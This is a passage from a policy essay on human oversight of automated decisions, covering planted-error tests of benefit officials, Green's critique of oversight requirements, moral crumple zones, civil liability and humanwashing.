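A benefit office can run realistic drills fairly safely because, if an official approves a planted file, the office can block the resulting letter. The airport data show that such tests can measure oversight, but the proposal from Hunter and colleagues is not evidence that drills improve it.

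### A worked example

Suppose the benefit software gets 4% of its decisions wrong. A tester takes 200 old files whose correct outcomes two experts have agreed on, and gives 40 of them a wrong recommendation and the other 160 the correct one. An official reviews these files mixed in with 800 current ones over about seven weeks, without knowing which are tests.

The official catches 26 of the 40 planted errors, a hit rate of 65%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 78%, so the test practically rules out both an official who approves almost everything and one who catches nine errors in ten. It cannot show whether the official meets a standard of 70%, since someone whose true rate was 70% would catch 26 or fewer in about 30% of tests. With 400 planted errors and the same hit rate, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 70%, but reviewing just the files with planted errors would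 take 80 hours. An office could divide those files among ten officials to estimate the team's average, but it would learn little about any one of them.

The overall rate can also hide a weakness. The official might have caught 19 of 20 planted payslip misreadings but only seven of 20 planted errors about who lived in the household. The test does not measure how well the official catches kinds of error that the tester did not think to plant.

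The test may also overstate how well the official catches errors, because people are more likely to notice things that turn up more often. Including the 32 wrong decisions expected among the genuine files, about 7% of the files contain an error, almost twice the usual share.

The tester must also score the correct files, because an official who overrides everything would catch all 40 errors. Standard airport tests record only hits and misses, but Buser and colleagues note that airports could also measure false alarms by showing complete images of harmless bags. Suppose the official wrongly overrides eight of the 160 correct recommendations, or 5%. In 1,000 ordinary files, the official would then fix 26 of the software's 40 errors but add 48, leaving 62. Under the break-even condition, review reduces errors only if the false-override rate is below 2.7%. The interval for the official's rate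 is about 2.6% to 9.6%, so the review probably adds errors overall. It could still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents do much more harm than those it causes.

Planted errors work best alongside records of real ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies log whether anyone reviewed an output, what defects it had, how serious they were and when someone found them. A benefit office could log the same details for errors found on appeal, and learn about kinds of error its testers never planted.

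The test can also cover the whole oversight process. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests that companies plant flaws across all of their AI agents' activity and report the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. A test of the reviewers alone would miss the flaws that the monitors never pass on to them.

### When the result falls short

The office should first find out why the official did not correct the 14 errors. If the household errors were visible only in a document that the screen did not show, the official needs better information. If the evidence was there but the official spent two minutes on each file, the workload is too high. An official who noticed the errors but was afraid to object needs protection from managers. Training would not fix any of these problems, though it may help an official who had enough time but did not understand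 the evidence.

Hunter and colleagues recommend a warning first, then training if the problem continues, and reorganising the work or even removing the AI if many people fail. An office should be careful about judging one person on 40 files. Someone with an unusually low score will often do better next time by chance, so improvement after training does not prove the training worked.

The office also has to correct decisions it has already made. At a hit rate of 65%, the official would have missed about 11 of the 32 wrong decisions in the genuine files, so someone else should recheck the files the official approved.

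Sometimes the right response is to fix the software. The EDPS says a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be used until its makers have dealt with the problem. If every official misses the same household errors, the office could stop using the software for those cases until the software handles them correctly.

### A model specification

A law or contract could use the following clauses. The frequencies are illustrative and should depend on the stakes.

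| Clause | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reviewers can change or reject any output before it takes effect, and can halt the system. The organisation practises a halt twice a year and records how long it takes. | Power to change the outcome |
| Reviewers see the evidence about the person as well as the output, and know which errors the system tends to make. | Access to information |
| Reviewers decide a random tenth of cases before seeing the output. Where the effects are hard to reverse, a second reviewer with different expertise decides separately. | Access to information |
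| If software selects the cases for review, reviewers also check a random sample of the rest. | Access to information |
| The organisation times careful reviews and sets a daily maximum accordingly. Cases above the maximum wait or go to another reviewer. | Capacity to act well |
| No target, bonus or appraisal rewards agreement with the system or speed alone. Nobody suffers for overriding or halting it in good faith. | Fitting motives |
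| Twice a year, and after any major change to the system, an independent tester plants wrong and correct outputs that cannot take effect. The tester reports the hit rate and false-override rate for each kind of error, with their confidence intervals. | All four, tested together |
| If the results miss the agreed standard, the organisation rechecks past approvals, corrects the cause and repeats the test. Until it passes, the organisation does not use the system for the affected decisions. | Whichever condition the test shows is missing |

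The agreed standard should cover the harm that remains after review, because the official would meet a minimum hit rate of 60% despite leaving 62 errors where the software alone left 40. It should also specify how to treat uncertainty. With 26 catches out of 40, the official would easily meet a contract's requirement of a hit rate of at least 50%. The official would narrowly fail if the contract required the whole confidence interval to be above 50%, because the lower end is 49.5%, and would need 27 catches to pass.

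## Can a human oversight requirement make things worse?

A human oversight requirement makes decisions worse if reviewers add more errors than they remove. It can also do harm by making a bad system look safe enough to use, or by letting an organisation blame junior staff when the system fails. Ben Green of the University of Michigan made the best-known version of this argument in his survey of 41 policy documents.

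### What the policies ask of people

The twenty documents that restrict solely automated decisions are all laws or bills. Fourteen others emphasise human discretion, and ten of those concern risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. In those ten, developers, agencies and courts defended controversial tools by pointing out that staff could override them. The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

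Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies requires. A ban on solely automated decisions changes little in courts or child welfare, where a person already makes the final decision, and elsewhere an organisation can avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer. Letting people override a system does little good if they cannot tell when they should. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

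The policies on meaningful input suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and consider all the relevant information. Green replies that judges can already disagree with risk scores and often do so harmfully, and that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Considering all the relevant information is also hard, because an algorithm changes what people focus on. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. A judge may therefore disagree with a score and still give risk more weight because of it.

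Newer evidence supports much of this, but not the claim that people generally fail at oversight. Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it, and child-welfare teams in Colorado seem to have used risk scores well. Green also acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores. These cases show that skilled staff can benefit from a tool, but not that a legal duty to review makes a bad tool safe, which is the assumption Green disputes.

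### How human review can excuse a bad system

Green also claims that oversight policies legitimise flawed algorithms because they seem to deal with the flaws. The main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the score's errors and biases and about defendants' right to a fair process, but it still let judges use the score if they exercised their own discretion and saw a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

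Green finds this contradictory. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so if it may never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to judges. The court's real doubts were about the quality of the score and whether it belonged in sentencing at all, and giving judges discretion resolves neither. Green also thinks an agency that expects its staff to override an algorithm often should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

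A human oversight requirement could make things worse by helping governments justify bad systems, but whether it does depends on what they would have done without it. Green shows that officials cite human review when they defend their systems. Austria's public employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision, but called it a "second opinion" when people raised concerns. The service might have kept the algorithm even if it had no reviewers to point to. Governments also adopt bad systems without any human review, as Australia did with Robodebt.

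Michigan used software that accused people of unemployment benefit fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that an audit later found 93% of these accusations to be wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case.

The reviewers probably achieved less than the gap suggests. Suppose they had received 1,000 accusations of the same quality, 930 of them wrong. Even if they kept all 70 correct ones, they would have had to reject 875 of the wrong ones, or 94%, to end up with 44% wrong. Few reviewers in any study have come close to that, so the accusations these reviewers received were probably more accurate to begin with. Even so, almost half of the accusations they approved were wrong, and the agency could have presented them as a safeguard.

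Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers keep requiring a human in the loop despite significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care, transport and finance. Green fears that the requirement lets bad systems into use, whereas Lobel's concern implies that it holds back good ones. A single law could do both, because it usually applies to accurate and inaccurate systems alike.

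### Green's alternative

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which focuses on the decision to adopt an algorithm. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence, and then get approval from the public or an elected body before using it.

The written report would first have to show that the use is acceptable. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, because they would be unjust even if the algorithm were more accurate. For other uses, the right role for the algorithm depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

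| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, wholly or mostly | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit |

This would support the division of work mentioned earlier for the benefit office, in which the software calculates payments and officials judge whether a couple really live together. Green warns that too much human involvement could even worsen decisions that need little discretion.

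If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would also need evidence that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing it in a laboratory, first with laypeople because that is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. The agency would then need a plan for monitoring its use, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

The agency would then publish the report for review. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments must report on a technology's uses and effects, and the City Council discusses the report in public before it approves or rejects the plan. Federal agencies could follow the procedure they use for new regulations, in which they invite comments and must respond to them.

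The burden of proof is the most convincing part of this proposal, since an agency could not use human reviewers to justify a system without evidence that they catch errors. The case for public review is weaker, because Green does not show that councils with such ordinances make better choices, and voters might approve a fraud detector that never flags people like them. The proposal also covers only government, so it would not apply to a supermarket chain that buys a hiring tool.

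### Who gets the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame an automated system's failure on an operator who had little control over the system. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and protecting the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus had already begun replacing these sensors on other aircraft because they could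 ice up, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot meets the standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover itself causes an accident, only the pilot can officially have failed. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act could have a similar effect. If people can understand and override a system's output and stop the system, its provider can argue that any error that gets through is the overseer's fault.

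Blame can lead to punishment. Ten sailors died in 2017 when the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship. The destroyer's captain had switched an unreliable navigation system to manual, not knowing that this turned off safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering without realising it. Crootof and colleagues report that the US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

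Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the police, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. A detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so officers would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches. Green would not excuse staff completely, but thinks their accountability should depend on whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to do the job.

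Elish draws on a few well-known accidents and describes how the public, particularly in America, assigns blame, not how courts do. The blame is not always misplaced, since Elish accepts that the Air France pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover. The public also doesn't always blame the human. When a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Wrong benefit decisions also tend to come to light slowly, over many cases, so the public may blame the system there as well, though an official who signed a single refusal that ended in tragedy is more likely to be blamed.

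### Civil liability

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people to claim compensation for harm involving AI. According to Wilson and colleagues, the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies a reason to say that they had a human in the loop without explaining what that person did. The Commission's plan to withdraw the proposal became public in February 2025. Withdrawing it removed that incentive, but also the help it would have offered other claimants, who must now rely mainly on national law.

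In an article on Spanish and French law, Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta proposes how national courts should handle such claims, according to the summary in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). The test would be whether the operator could really control the process and did so, regardless of who signed the decision. Control would require access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of disagreeing with it and the power to intervene.

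To establish liability, the claimant must show that poor oversight caused the harm, not just that it occurred. If the operator lacked control, the court would have to determine who controlled the relevant conditions, because liability would not automatically pass to the employer or the provider. Breaching Article 14 or 26 of the AI Act could help show a lack of proper care but would not by itself create liability.

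Proving causation is difficult because even a careful reviewer misses some errors. Silva Urdaneta suggests that courts could use the loss-of-chance doctrine, which compensates people for losing a chance at a better outcome. Suppose a rushed official confirms a wrong refusal that costs an applicant €6,000. In tests, officials catch 20% of such errors at that pace and 65% when they have enough time. Of 100 errors, rushed officials miss 80, and officials with enough time would have caught 45 of those 80, assuming they catch everything the rushed ones do. The applicant therefore lost about a 56% chance of a correct decision, and a court could award about €3,400. If managers set the pace, the employer would be the obvious defendant.

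This proposal would match liability to control much better than checking for a signature. But it depends on evidence about workloads, screens and instructions, which the employer holds, and according to the article, Spanish and French rules on evidence and employers' liability may lead to different results. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, may help someone injured by a machine, but it does not cover a lost job or a refused benefit.

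Badly designed liability can also make reviewers less independent. Many American states require doctors to check an algorithm's score before they prescribe opioids and similar drugs. The company that makes the score insists that it does not replace the doctor's judgement. But Crootof and colleagues point out that a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high-risk score may face prosecution, while if the score is wrong, the patient is the one who suffers by going without pain relief. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop (2025)* argues more generally that failures are often outside the human's control, and that the law should stop scapegoating the people involved.

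### What the person is there to do

Adding a human reviewer to an automated system can combine the weaknesses of both. A slow reviewer can hold up a fast system, and a biased reviewer can make a consistent system inconsistent. Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers fall into the trap of assuming that adding a flexible person to an inflexible algorithm will provide the best of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

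"Humans in the Loop", a paper by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, asks lawmakers to state what role the human overseer should play, and lists nine possibilities. Some are familiar, such as correcting errors, giving reasons and taking responsibility. Others are less often admitted, such as slowing a system down, protecting jobs or showing that the authorities have done something. The role determines what the person needs. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions must understand them but doesn't need the power to change them, and someone who is there only to take the blame needs neither.

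When a person's role in an AI system is not stated, it is easy to exaggerate the value of having them there. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", companies' exaggeration of how green they are. They suggest asking whether the person takes part in actual decisions or only in training the system, what effect the person is supposed to have, and what evidence there is of that effect. They regard a claim of human involvement as probable humanwashing if the person has no evident effect.

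These are good questions for anyone buying a system. But the test is too harsh as a verdict, because most organisations have never measured what their reviewers achieve, and a lack of evidence doesn't prove that they achieve nothing. A person may also matter for reasons other than changing the result.

### When accuracy is not the point

One such reason is that people may have a right to a human decision even if a machine would decide more accurately. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of this argument. In the strong version, letting a machine make an important decision about someone treats them as an object, while having a human make it shows them respect. In the weak version, the human matters because they do something useful for the person, such as listening, explaining or considering individual circumstances.

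The argument is strongest for criminal sentencing. Even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than a judge, a defendant could reasonably want to hear the reasons for the sentence from someone who understands what prison means. The argument is weak when software schedules sewer maintenance. Some scholars reject the strong version even for decisions about people, and one has called it "neo-Luddite".

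Evidence that reviewers miss errors does not refute this argument, but accepting it can mean more wrong decisions. In the earlier example of a tested benefit official, review raised the number of wrong decisions from 40 to 62 per 1,000. Someone who thinks every applicant has a right to a human decision must accept those 22 extra errors, some of which may leave a family without money. Letting applicants choose whether a human decides their case would reduce the number of extra errors, although people who don't know they can choose would lose out. The argument also doesn't justify rubber-stamping, so anyone who cares about dignity should want a demanding duty of review rather than a nominal one.

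People can also notice circumstances that the data omit. Crootof and colleagues imagine a system that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions would see that the estimate is wrong. The developers could add a question about transfusions, but they cannot foresee every relevant circumstance. Human review helps in such cases only if the reviewer learns the unusual fact and gives it the right weight. The better bail judges managed this, but most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Adjusting every case also means similar people no longer get similar treatment.

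Human oversight is better suited to appeals than to routine checking. The applicant knows which facts are wrong and has a reason to say so, and the official has one disputed case to consider instead of a long queue. Experiments on people who monitor hundreds of mostly correct outputs are therefore weak evidence of how well people hear appeals. AI systems can now read complaints and weigh new evidence too, so the main reason to have a human hear appeals is that the applicant can question someone with authority and hold them responsible. Green's objection still applies, since the people with the strongest cases may never appeal.

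### Making a weak duty stronger

Lawmakers can also improve a poor requirement without abandoning it. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act because it did not require organisations using high-risk systems to train overseers, give them authority or protect them from fatigue. Article 26 of the final Act addresses part of this criticism but sets no limit on workload.

The social psychologist Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that oversight in American government could become "procedural theater". Spatola found that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the system later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to spot even obvious errors. A reviewer who passes a test in the first week may therefore fail it after six months,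 and Spatola wants agencies to test people after repeated use.

A duty that requires such tests is close to what Green wants from an agency before it adopts a system. But the duty would let the agency use the system once its reviewers pass. Green would also ask whether the agency should use it at all, because even perfect reviewers would only make an unjust system run more smoothly.

Stronger oversight duties usually focus on the reviewer and the screen. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends more on relationships among people, including those between colleagues, between users and developers, and between users and the people their decisions affect. Professionals learn partly by asking each other for advice, and a confident answer from an AI system may make them stop asking. Developers need to study how an office works, and staff can help them fix data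 and improve the system.

In the benefit office, this could mean a weekly meeting about difficult files, regular visits from a developer and a phone number that applicants can call before a refusal becomes final. Banks's theory draws on research about professional expertise in general, not on trials of oversight, but it fits some of the evidence. The child-welfare teams in Colorado discussed each family together, and the only Uber driver who the Amsterdam court thought had received real human intervention was the one Uber had interviewed.

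Close relationships can also spread mistakes if officials defer to colleagues they respect, so they would still need to judge each file independently before discussing it.
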